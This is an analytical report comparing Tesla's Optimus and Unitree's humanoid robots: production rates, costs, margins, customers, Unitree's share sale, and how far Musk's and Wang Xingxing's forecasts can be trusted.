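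The goal of 1,000 robots a week probably matters more to Optimus in the near term than the goal of 20,000. With 1,000 a week, Tesla could find out within months whether large-scale practice works. The extra 19,000 would be useful only once the robots could do jobs that customers will pay for, and they were still weak at tasks they had not been trained on. Tiarsmith calls this a research problem that building more robots faster won't solve, while Musk's plan for the Academy relies on more robots being part of the solution. Tiarsmith is surely right that a millionth robot wouldn't help solve it. The first ten thousand may well help, as Musk expects, although he also said in October that the main bottleneck was the design of the AI.

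Durability affects the number of working robots as much as output does. Musk said that Tesla had to make sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. He did not say that the current ones do, but if they did, a factory making 300 a week could keep only about 1,300 in service, because every new robot after that would replace a worn-out one. If they lasted a year, the same factory could keep more than 15,000 in service.

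### The tenfold rise

Tesla's defenders can fairly point to how fast output grew. It rose roughly tenfold in a few months, from a few dozen robots a week to several hundred, while the company was still converting the factory. That is more than three doublings, and reaching 20,000 a week would take about six more. The figure comes from the same people who reported the fragile hands and bad suppliers, and if they are reliable about those problems, they are presumably reliable about the growth.

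The argument about the slowest part also works in Tesla's favour. If the hand limits production and most of the equipment for a million robots a year is in place, a better hand could allow a large, immediate increase in output. A company that had bought only enough machines for its current needs would first have to order more. Tesla has the money to keep going until it has a better hand. Taneja put its capital spending for 2026 at about $20 billion, though most of that is not for robots.

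However, nobody at Tesla seems to have expected the early pace to last. Output rose tenfold between the middle of the second quarter and the middle of August, doubling about once a month. At that pace, it would grow from 300 robots a week in mid-August to 20,000 by mid-February 2027. Musk estimated October 2027 at the earliest. The managers' goal of 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 also implied slower growth, with output doubling about every two and a half months.

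The first tenfold rise was also the easiest. It added perhaps 270 robots a week, and Tesla could have achieved much of that by putting more people on more shifts. To add the remaining 19,700 or so a week, Tesla needs automated assembly, suppliers that can deliver good parts by the million, and a finished hand design. The growth up to August is decent evidence that Tesla can build 1,000 robots a week, perhaps a little later than its managers hoped, but weak evidence that it can build 20,000. Because Tesla missed targets in earlier years, even the estimate of "at least a year" may be optimistic.

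## What Unitree had built and who bought it

Unitree made 31,748 robots in 2025, but 26,032 of them were robot dogs. It made 5,716 humanoids, or about 110 a week. The company published these figures in its share prospectus in May 2026, so they are more reliable than the estimates of Tesla's output, which came from unnamed sources.

Unitree counts a robot when the factory finishes it, when it ships, and when the company can book the revenue.

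| 2025 | Made | Shipped | Sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 5,716 | 5,511 | 5,215 |
| Robot dogs | 26,032 | Not given | 23,037 |

The 5,500 humanoids that most articles cite are the ones Unitree shipped, not counting two-armed robots on wheels. Unitree shipped about 300 more humanoids than it sold because some customers had not yet signed for or approved them. The gap is larger for robot dogs, mainly because thousands were in the warehouses of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that settles with Unitree later.

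A robot that Unitree counts as sold may not have reached its user. Offline dealers brought in 38% of the company's main revenue in 2025, and when a dealer in China buys robots outright, Unitree records the sale as soon as the dealer signs for them.

### Estimating the 2026 rate

The prospectus gives no unit counts for 2026. In February, TechNode's *Unitree CEO says robot capability comparable to 10-year-old* (2026) reported that Unitree expected to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids during the year, or 192 to 385 a week.

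That target covers all humanoid models for one year, so it isn't directly comparable with Wang's statement in October that Unitree had produced 10,000 to 20,000 G1s since May 2024. In their report for Xinhua, 徐 and 刘 gave the G1 total as more than 10,000. This is consistent with Wang's range, which is so wide that only its lower end is very useful.

Knuhtsen and colleagues heard in early June that Unitree might ship its 10,000th humanoid within weeks, which is the best clue to its actual shipping rate. Unitree had shipped 6,057 by the end of 2025. If it reached 10,000 at the end of June, it shipped about 3,940 in half a year, or roughly 150 a week. If that date is off by up to two weeks either way, the rate was between about 140 and 165 a week.

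Unitree's revenue fits that estimate. It was about 1.15 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Humanoids brought in about half of revenue in 2025. If they did so again in the first half of 2026, an output of 150 a week implies an average price of about 147,000 yuan, a little below the 2025 average. An output of 300 a week implies about 74,000 yuan, less than half the 2025 average. A big shift to cheaper models could explain such a drop, but an output of 150 a week fits the revenue without one.

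The G1 total gives a looser limit on Unitree's production in 2026. Unitree made 6,261 humanoids of all models in 2024 and 2025. Even if all of them were G1s, the company must have made at least 3,740 more by 22 October 2026 to pass 10,000, or about 89 a week. If Wang's upper figure of 20,000 were right, Unitree would have made at least 327 a week.

If the estimate of 150 a week is right, Unitree had to ship about 230 a week in the second half to reach even the low end of its target. That seems possible, since it usually earns a relatively large share of its revenue in the fourth quarter.

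Unitree may also have lost market share while it grew. Campbell puts its 2025 shipments at over a quarter of the world market. Xinhua reports that all makers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Unitree's 3,940 would be about a fifth of that. The two market totals may count different kinds of robot, so this is weak evidence of a decline.

### Prices fell faster than costs

Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 260,400 yuan in 2024 and 166,400 yuan (about $24,500 at the August 2026 exchange rate) in 2025. Dividing the production cost of its humanoids by the number sold gives about 80,100 yuan each in 2024 and 61,300 in 2025. The average price fell by 36% and the cost per robot by 23%.

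As a result, the gross margin on humanoids, the share of the price left after production costs, fell from 69% to 63%. Unitree gives two reasons in the prospectus. The medium-sized G1 has a lower price and margin than the full-size H1, and the company cut prices to strengthen its position.

It could afford to, because its overall gross margin in 2025 was 60%, compared with 38% for UBTech and 41% for Leju, two other Chinese humanoid makers. If Unitree had charged 100,000 yuan for its average humanoid, it would still have had a margin of about 39%. But gross margin leaves out the cost of research and advertising, and Unitree was about to spend much more on both.

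Knuhtsen and colleagues examined the G1's design, talked to component makers, and estimated that its parts cost $8,976. That is close to Unitree's own average cost of 61,300 yuan (about $9,000) per robot, although Unitree's figure includes labour and overheads and covers all models. The researchers also heard of deals at well under $20,000 per robot, so the average price has probably fallen again in 2026.

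At an online investor meeting on 7 August, Unitree's executives said that developing the core parts themselves was the key to controlling costs, according to the Chinese newspaper report *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026). The humanoids share some parts with Unitree's robot dogs. Because Unitree also makes 26,000 dogs a year, it can develop and order those parts for far more than 5,700 robots.

### A factory with very little machinery

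Unitree designs its own motors, gearboxes and lidar (laser sensors that measure distance), and assembles its core components and finished robots itself. But it buys most of the parts for them, and mechanical parts account for about half of its spending on materials. Outside firms also mould plastic, treat metal surfaces, mount chips on circuit boards and wind some of the motors.

Most of the people who assemble Unitree's robots work for labour contractors. The company had 516 employees of its own at the end of 2025, 184 of them in research and development. It paid the contractors 68 million yuan that year, up from 19 million in 2024.

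Chen quotes the prospectus as describing assembly as mainly manual, and the accounts are consistent with that. At the end of 2025, Unitree's machinery had a book value (its cost less depreciation) of 11.2 million yuan. Chen puts this at about $1.7 million, or about $50 for each robot the company made that year. Unitree owned no land or buildings and rented all its premises.

Unitree says in its prospectus that it has no fixed design capacity because it can move workers between production lines, so there is no Unitree figure to compare with Tesla's planned capacity. Unitree's humanoid output rose from 545 in 2024 to 5,716 in 2025. Because the work was manual, the company could meet much of that increase by adding workers instead of waiting for new machines.

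The method also has risks. Unitree warned investors that it might struggle to replace a contractor that left suddenly, and that differences in workers' skills could lead to more faulty robots. Unitree would need a vast workforce to make millions of robots this way.

Chen estimates that at American wages, labour would rise from 8% to about 40% of Unitree's production cost, and the robots would cost about 50% more to make. That helps explain why Tesla wants an automated line in California while Unitree can manage with old winding machines in Hangzhou. It also means Unitree would lose part of its price advantage if it had to build robots in the United States.

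### Why halving the labour in a motor saves so little

Unitree is building an automated line for its motors. In its replies to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, which Chen cites, the company estimates that the line will cut the labour needed for each motor by 57%, but the cost of making one of its models by only 1.7%.

The difference comes from how little of a robot's cost is labour. Applying the company's overall 2025 cost shares to an average humanoid gives this breakdown:

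| Part of the cost | Share | Yuan per humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 81.7% | 50,100 |
| Overheads | 10.2% | 6,300 |
| Direct labour | 8.1% | 4,900 |
| Total | 100% | 61,300 |

If Unitree cut all its direct labour costs by 57%, it would save about 4.6% of the total cost, but the line affects only the work on motors. A 1.7% saving on this robot is about 1,040 yuan. If that is 57% of the cost of the labour in its motors, that labour originally cost about 1,830 yuan, or 3% of the robot's total cost. A line that needed no workers could therefore save at most 3%.

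The calculation is approximate, because Unitree's estimate is for one model and the cost shares cover everything it sells. The 8% labour share may also be slightly low, because Unitree paid contractors 68 million yuan but lists only 54 million as direct labour in the cost of goods sold. Some of the difference may be counted in overheads, or in the cost of robots it had not yet sold. Counting all 68 million as labour would raise the share to about 10%, which would barely change the result.

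Unitree could save as much by getting its suppliers to cut prices by about 2%. It has already reduced labour costs without much machinery. Direct labour cost per robot sold, counting dogs and humanoids together, fell from about 3,900 yuan in 2023 to 1,900 in 2025. The company attributes the fall to larger volumes, more standardised work and more skilled workers.

The motor line might still be worth building to improve quality. According to TechNode, Wang named the low share of usable core components in mass production as one of the industry's bottlenecks. A machine that winds every motor the same way could reduce rejects, which waste materials as well as labour. Neither Chen nor TechNode gives Unitree's own reject rate, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

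### Mostly researchers, and very few factories

About three quarters of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from research and education, according to Chen, who again cites the replies to the exchange. Less than 5% came from factories and other industrial work. Chen adds that at least half of the revenue Unitree classes as "industry" came from robots giving guided tours at companies.

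The factory share is a few hundred robots at most. Unitree's humanoid revenue in 2025 was 868 million yuan, and 5% of that is equivalent to about 260 robots at the average price. Knuhtsen and colleagues independently estimate that Unitree shipped up to about 250 humanoids for working pilots or deployments that year. They found one company with 30 G1s and several with five or six, and people remotely controlled most of the robots at work.

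The research sales are good evidence that the G1 is useful to researchers. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Nvidia, Apple and Meta were buying hundreds of G1s, and these companies could afford other robots or build their own. Demand was also broad. Counting sales of both robot dogs and humanoids, Unitree's five largest customers accounted for only 12% of its revenue in 2025, and buyers outside mainland China accounted for about 44%.

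A robot that fails at most household jobs can still be worth its price to a laboratory, because the failures are part of what the laboratory studies. The laboratory may even prefer a robot that comes with little software. Unitree says in its prospectus that by the end of 2025 it had not yet put its own general AI model into its products on a large scale. Its customers were buying a body that could walk and balance, and many of them planned to write the rest of the software themselves.

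The small factory share is weaker evidence that the robots cannot do industrial work. Some factories may have been waiting for lower prices or safety rules, and the figures predate the 2026 improvements. Factory sales could also double without raising the factory share if research sales doubled too. The number of robots that factories bought after a trial would be better evidence, but neither Chen nor Knuhtsen and colleagues report it.

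Unitree will eventually need other buyers, because a university laboratory can use a few humanoids, while a warehouse operator might use thousands. The company warned in the prospectus that short-term demand, such as for rented robots, was weakening, which could set off price cuts across the industry. It also acknowledged that, outside particular settings, consumers did not yet have a pressing need for general-purpose robots.

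Unitree's foreign sales carry a political risk. John Moolenaar, an American congressman who co-sponsored the bill to restrict Chinese robots, accused Unitree of benefiting from "generous state subsidies", according to Campbell. Unitree's 2025 accounts show 17.7 million yuan in government grants, about 5% of its pre-tax profit. That total excludes other help, such as orders from public universities, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but the company would have been profitable without the direct grants.

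### What the share sale paid for

Unitree offered 40.4 million new shares in an official notice published in August under its Chinese name (宇树科技, 2026). The sale raised about 6.1 billion yuan before fees, based on the price of 150.80 yuan per share that 郑 reports. Unitree had originally sought up to 4.2 billion yuan, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026).

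The prospectus divides the 4.2 billion yuan among four projects:

- 2.02 billion for AI models
- 1.11 billion for research on robot bodies
- 445 million for new products
- 624 million for a manufacturing base

Unitree plans to spend only 15% of the money on the factory, but that is about 56 times the book value of its machinery at the end of 2025. The spending on AI models is an even bigger change for a company that became profitable by making cheap robot bodies. Nearly half of the money will go to the robots' "brain", the part that Wang expects outside companies to develop best. That is about 14 times what Unitree spent on all research and development in 2025.

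The shares opened at 1,100 yuan on 19 August, more than seven times the issue price. That valued the company at about 445 billion yuan, roughly 260 times its 2025 revenue. Investors were counting on Unitree to make robots it had not yet made, and on customers to find new uses for them. By the following Monday the shares had fallen well below their opening price.

Its business was growing much more slowly than that price implied. Revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, then rose year on year by 68% in the first quarter of 2026 and, based on the half-year figure, by about 39% in the second. First-quarter profit before one-off items fell by 53%, to 40 million yuan, because Unitree spent more on research and on publicity around the Spring Festival television gala. Half-year revenue was still slightly above the range the company had forecast in May.

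### Unitree's weekly rate beside Tesla's

Tesla was probably making humanoids faster than Unitree by August 2026, if the unnamed sources were right about its output.

| Company and period | Humanoids a week | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree, 2025 | 106 | Shipments, averaged over the year |
| Unitree, first half of 2026 | About 150 | Shipments, estimated from the expected date of the 10,000th |
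| Unitree, target for 2026 | 192 to 385 | Shipments, averaged over the year |
| Tesla, August 2026 | Several hundred | Robots made, according to unnamed sources |

Unitree had grown since 2025, so comparing Tesla's August rate with Unitree's 2025 average alone would be unfair. At 150 a week, Unitree would still have been behind Tesla if Tesla was making 300. Unitree could have matched that rate if it was near the middle of its target range by August, but the available figures are not enough to tell whether it was.

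Unitree had a large lead in total output. Tesla made only a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter, and even at 300 a week it would have needed about 20 weeks to match the 6,057 humanoids Unitree had shipped by the end of 2025. But most of Unitree's humanoids were probably G1s, which are smaller and simpler than Optimus and take less work to manufacture.

The two production rates also have different limits. Unitree plans production around expected sales and keeps some extra stock, so its output depends partly on demand at its prices, and it might have been able to make more robots. Tesla kept most of its robots, so its output depended on parts and assembly rather than on outside customers.

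A robot that Tesla keeps can still be valuable, for example by revealing a weak gear before a customer finds it. But Tesla itself decides whether that robot is worth having, and it can accept a high cost because it also learns from the robot. When a laboratory pays Unitree about $25,000 for a G1, an outside buyer has decided that the robot is worth the price for at least one purpose. Unitree had sold more than 5,600 humanoids by the end of 2025, while Tesla did not expect to deliver its first Optimus to an outside company until about the end of 2027.

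## How far the two companies' forecasts can be trusted

Unitree's plan depends on general AI models soon becoming good enough to run robots, and Tesla's depends on Optimus being useful by about the end of 2027. Wang has named a test for judging whether his forecast has come true, but he has changed the date by which he expects it to be met several times. Musk forecasts specific dates and quantities, and Tesla has missed most of the targets that have come due.

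### What the 80% test measures

In the full version of Wang's test, the "ChatGPT moment" arrives when a robot following spoken or written instructions can complete about 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings. The Next Web's *Unitree's founder says robots are nearing a 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) adds a condition from a speech Wang gave in Shanghai in November 2025, that the robot gets no training for the scene beforehand. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025), a report on the same speech, gives only one of the two percentages.

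The second percentage makes the test easier to pass. A robot that does 80% of tasks in 80% of homes, and none in the rest, completes only 64% of tasks overall.

"80% of tasks" can also mean two things. The robot could always manage eight kinds of job out of ten and never the other two, or it could manage every kind of job eight times out of ten. In the first case its owner soon learns which jobs to give it, but in the second the owner has to check everything it does.

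The score depends even more on which tasks are chosen. In the outside tests of GPT-6 Astra, a robot arm put a block into a bowl in 95% of attempts and fitted a puzzle piece in 10%. The same arm would score 86.5% and pass if nine tasks out of ten were as easy as the block and the rest as hard as the puzzle, but an even split would lower its score to 52.5%. None of the reported versions of Wang's test includes a list of tasks, so a company could pass it by choosing mostly easy ones.

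A robot's success rate also depends on how much work counts as one task. Suppose a robot has to clear a table in five steps: find a cup, pick it up, carry it to the kitchen, open the dishwasher and put the cup in the rack. If each step counts as a task and succeeds 80% of the time, and failures are independent, the robot finishes the whole chore about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). To finish it 80% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time.

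Failures in a real home would not be fully independent. If they all came from one cause, such as poor light, they would happen on the same attempts, and the robot could finish the chore up to 80% of the time. If failures were independent, allowing one retry per step would raise the chance of finishing the chore from 33% to 82%.

If "clear the table" counts as a single task, 80% is a demanding standard, but a household that made ten requests a day would still see about two failures. Wang calls the 80% mark a tipping point for the industry's growth, which is a more modest claim than saying the robot would be a finished product.

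### How Wang's dates moved

Wang has forecast the breakthrough at least five times since August 2025. *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives two ranges from that year's World Robot Conference, three to five years in the headline and one to three in the summary. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Wang set an outer limit of five years. In spring 2026 he forecast two to three years, according to CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026), and in July he said two to three years "at the fastest", according to TechNews 科技新報's *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026).

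The changes are easier to follow as calendar dates:

| Forecast made | Wang's estimate | Dates it implies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | One to three years, five at the latest | August 2026 to August 2028, or August 2030 at the latest |
| April 2026 | Two to three years | April 2028 to April 2029 |
| July 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest | July 2028 to July 2029 at the earliest |
| 20 August 2026 | Two to three years if fast, five to ten if slow | August 2028 to August 2029, or August 2031 to August 2036 |
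| 22 October 2026 | One to two years if fast, two to three if slow | October 2027 to October 2028, or October 2028 to October 2029 |

Between August and October 2026, Wang brought the earliest date in his forecast forward by only ten months, but the latest by almost seven years. This left almost no allowance for slow progress.

The August forecast had the opposite fault, a range that The Next Web calls "wide enough to accommodate almost any outcome". That criticism is fair, since nobody could have shown the forecast to be wrong before 2036. But a wide range can also honestly reflect what the forecaster knows. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant quoted by RTHK, called Wang "notably sober" about what robots could do at the time.

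Wang had already shortened his forecast before the Hangzhou speech. At an industrial fair in Shanghai that opened on 12 October, he said the turning point could come within a year or two, and that his biggest mistake of the past decade or so was "not believing in AI enough". China Daily's 23 October article covers the Hangzhou speech, so it gives only the shorter forecast.

In Hangzhou he also predicted, more specifically, that someone would be able to take any Unitree robot into an unfamiliar home and have it tidy a room after one spoken sentence, perhaps as early as 2027, according to 极客公园. Российская газета gives the date as 2027 or 2028. Tidying a room is one kind of chore, so a robot could do it and still be far from passing the 80% test.

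### Whether GPT-6 justified the change

Wang said he had shortened his forecast because general AI models were improving quickly. He told the Shanghai audience that major updates were arriving every month or two, and that Unitree was trying GPT-6 on all kinds of robots with very good results. He thought GPT-7, which he expected in 2027, might remove the remaining bottlenecks. The headline of TechRadar's *Robots could get a 'ChatGPT moment'* dropped his "might" and stated that the moment will "be powered by" GPT-7.

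In Hangzhou he also pointed out that AI had solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics, which is a good reason to expect more surprises from these models. A general model can also steer a robot through a painting without training for that job, which is probably a reason to expect household robots sooner.

It is less clear that GPT-6 helps with the last few millimetres of a movement, which Wang considered the hardest problem. A model that plans better improves the part that was already working best. In Leifeng's transcript of the August speech, Wang explained that a language model works with text, which is digital from start to finish, whereas a robot's sensors and motors add physical error at every step.

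A better general model could still help indirectly, by detecting that the hand has missed and trying again, or by writing better control code for the self-evolving loop. Wang's argument holds only if one of these works, and the 10% score on the puzzle piece suggests that GPT-6 alone was not enough.

Bringing the earliest date forward by ten months therefore seems a reasonable response to GPT-6, but dropping the five-to-ten-year case does not. To drop it, Wang would have to be confident that no remaining obstacle will take more than three years to solve, and two months of tests with a new model can't show that.

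The forecast also covers only software. Wang says real adoption needs factories that make at least ten million robots a year, but he has not said when they will exist. In 2025 he was talking about shipping one million a year. The Next Web puts Chinese shipments at more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, about twice the world total that Xinhua reported. Even at the higher count, annual output would have to grow about 125-fold to reach ten million. If it doubled every year, that would take until 2033, so even if the software were ready in 2028, most households that wanted a robot would still have to wait.

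### Musk's targets and what came of them

Musk's first date for delivering Optimus to other companies has passed. In April 2024 he said that Optimus would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and that deliveries to other companies would begin in 2025 (Fortune, 2024). He later pushed both dates back, saying that Optimus would be in "low production" for Tesla's own use by 2025 and, "hopefully", in high production for other companies in 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

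Tesla's production targets for Optimus in 2025 shrank during the year. On Tesla's January call, Musk said the internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year, but that the company would probably miss it, Fortune (2025) reported. By the company-wide meeting in March, the target was 5,000, according to Quartr's *Tesla (TSLA) Tesla All-Hands summary*. Nearly eight months into the year, Tesla had built only a few hundred, according to Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025), which relies on The Information's sources. At an even pace towards 5,000, Tesla would have built about 3,300 by then.

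Longport, an investment platform, said after the October 2025 call that Tesla had originally planned 50,000 robots for 2026, and that Musk had reportedly abandoned the 2025 target, mainly because of the hands. At its August 2026 rate of several hundred robots a week, Tesla would build roughly 6,000 to 18,000 in the last four and a half months of the year. It built far fewer in the months before, so the 2026 total would be well short of 50,000.

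| Target | When Musk or Tesla gave it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to other companies in 2025 | April 2024 | None |
| High production for other companies in 2026 | By mid-2024, as a hope | Production under way, but no outside deliveries |
| 5,000 robots in 2025 | March 2025 | A few hundred by August 2025, according to unnamed sources |
| 50,000 robots in 2026 | By October 2025 | Almost certainly missed |
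| Unveiling of V3 in the first quarter of 2026 | October 2025 | About eight months late |
| Start of production in 2026 | January to July 2026 | Met by October |
| Outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | October 2026 | Still open |

The delay to V3 is easy to check because unveilings are public. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk still gave no date for the unveiling, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026).

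The missed date for outside sales is the most informative entry. In April 2024, Tesla's deadline was the end of 2025, 20 months away. In October 2026, the new deadline was the end of 2027, about 14 months away, so the remaining wait had shortened by about six months in 30 months. The date has been steadier recently, though. TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026) reports that Musk promised public sales for 2027, and he has not changed the year since.

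Tesla's written updates are more careful than Musk's remarks. The *Q1 2026 Update* said that the Cybercab, the Semi truck and the Megapack 3 battery were on schedule for volume production starting in 2026. For Optimus, it said only that Tesla was installing lines "in anticipation of volume production", and gave no year. The *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) added the year but dropped the word "volume". Production did start in 2026, consistent with the updates, but the forecast of 50,000 robots was misleading.

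Tesla has also met near-term dates for starting production of other products. Musk said the Cybercab would enter production in April 2026, and the second-quarter update confirms that it did so in that quarter. But a company can meet such a date by making a few units, and volume production takes longer. In 2017 Musk wanted Tesla to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December, and it reached that rate in the middle of 2018. The Model 3 is a good precedent for expecting Tesla to reach its production targets eventually, but Tesla was about half a year late with a car that needed far fewer new parts than Optimus.

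Gear supply is one obstacle to mass-producing Optimus. A million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, the compact precision gearboxes used in robot joints, or about six times current annual world output, according to 量子位 (2026), a Chinese AI news outlet. By that estimate, current output would be enough for about 167,000 Optimus robots a year, or 3,200 a week. When a shareholder raised the problem on 3 December, Musk replied that Tesla was inventing new ways to make the gears but named no suppliers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

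At the same meeting he said that Optimus could reach people's homes in about a year. In October he had described the first outside customers as companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. Homes are much less predictable than factories, and Tesla published nothing in those six weeks to explain why Optimus could now reach them so soon.

### What each company gains from optimism

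Musk told the December meeting that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, though it brings in none today. He has also said the robot could lift Tesla's value to $25 trillion, according to Futurism's *Rock 'Em Robots* (2025). The car business, which pays for the robot, is weak. 胡 reported that car revenue fell by 3% and operating profit by 56% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. As Tesla earns less from cars, its share price depends more on investors believing in products it does not yet sell.

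On Tesla's January 2026 call, executives warned that the Optimus ramp would be slow and that the robot would not matter financially at first, according to MarketBeat (2026). 易 concluded from the October call that nobody should expect large-scale sales in 2027. These warnings are more credible than Tesla's promises because they went against its short-term interest, although they also make it easier for Tesla to excuse missing its targets later.

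Unitree has a similar incentive to make optimistic forecasts. Only very rapid growth could justify its opening share price in August, and its strategy depends on other companies' AI models improving soon.

Yet Wang gave his most cautious forecast the day after the listing, when investors were most enthusiastic and a confident prediction would have pleased them most. Someone who cared only about the share price would probably not have mentioned ten years. The shares fell by about 19% that day, although a fall is unsurprising after such a large first-day gain. The timing of that forecast makes it more believable that he changed his mind in October because of GPT-6, even though the change also suited his company.

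### What to look for by the end of 2027

Wang's main forecast will still be unresolved at the end of 2027, because his fast case runs until October 2028. His prediction about tidying an unfamiliar home can be checked sooner. Success would support it if independent testers chose the homes, used a robot that anyone can buy, gave it one spoken instruction and published every attempt.

A fuller test might use 20 homes with ten tasks in each. Because of chance, a robot that succeeds at exactly 80% of tasks would complete at least eight of the ten in only about 68% of the homes, so it would usually fail a strict version of Wang's test. A robot that succeeds at 90% would complete at least eight in about 93% of the homes.

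If OpenAI releases GPT-7 in 2027, outsiders could test Wang's reasoning more cheaply by connecting the model to the same $150 arm and repeating the puzzle task. A rise from two successes in 20 attempts to 15 or more would support his view that general models can solve the last-millimetre problem. If GPT-7 planned much better but still missed the slot, his October forecast would look too optimistic. It would also be a bad sign if he were still saying "one to two years" in late 2027, because his predicted date would have slipped by about a year.

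Wang's forecast is about the whole industry, so it could come true without helping Unitree. If a Google model in another company's robot passed the test in 2028, Wang would have been right about the technology, but Unitree might still lose customers.

Musk's forecast can be checked against two earlier dates. Tesla plans to put the AI5 chip into Optimus around April 2027, and on 3 December Musk forecast volume production of the chip for the second quarter. If either slips to the autumn, deliveries by the end of the year become doubtful. The clearest evidence in his favour would be a paid delivery to a company that Musk does not run, followed by Optimus revenue in Tesla's accounts. Deliveries to SpaceX would technically be outside Tesla, but they would be weak evidence of demand from other buyers.

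Tesla could publish an output figure or a capacity for Fremont in its quarterly table. A sustained rate of several thousand robots a week by December 2027 would be a strong result, though well below 20,000. A few hundred a week would mean almost no growth since August 2026 and would count heavily against the claim of production at scale. Musk gave no deadline for reaching 20,000 a week, so missing that rate by December 2027 would not contradict him.

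Small deliveries to a few industrial customers around the end of 2027, or some months later, seem plausible because Tesla has a working production line and controls whom it supplies first. Deliveries to homes on the same schedule seem unlikely because the robot would need to handle unfamiliar objects and rooms, which Tesla has not yet shown it doing.
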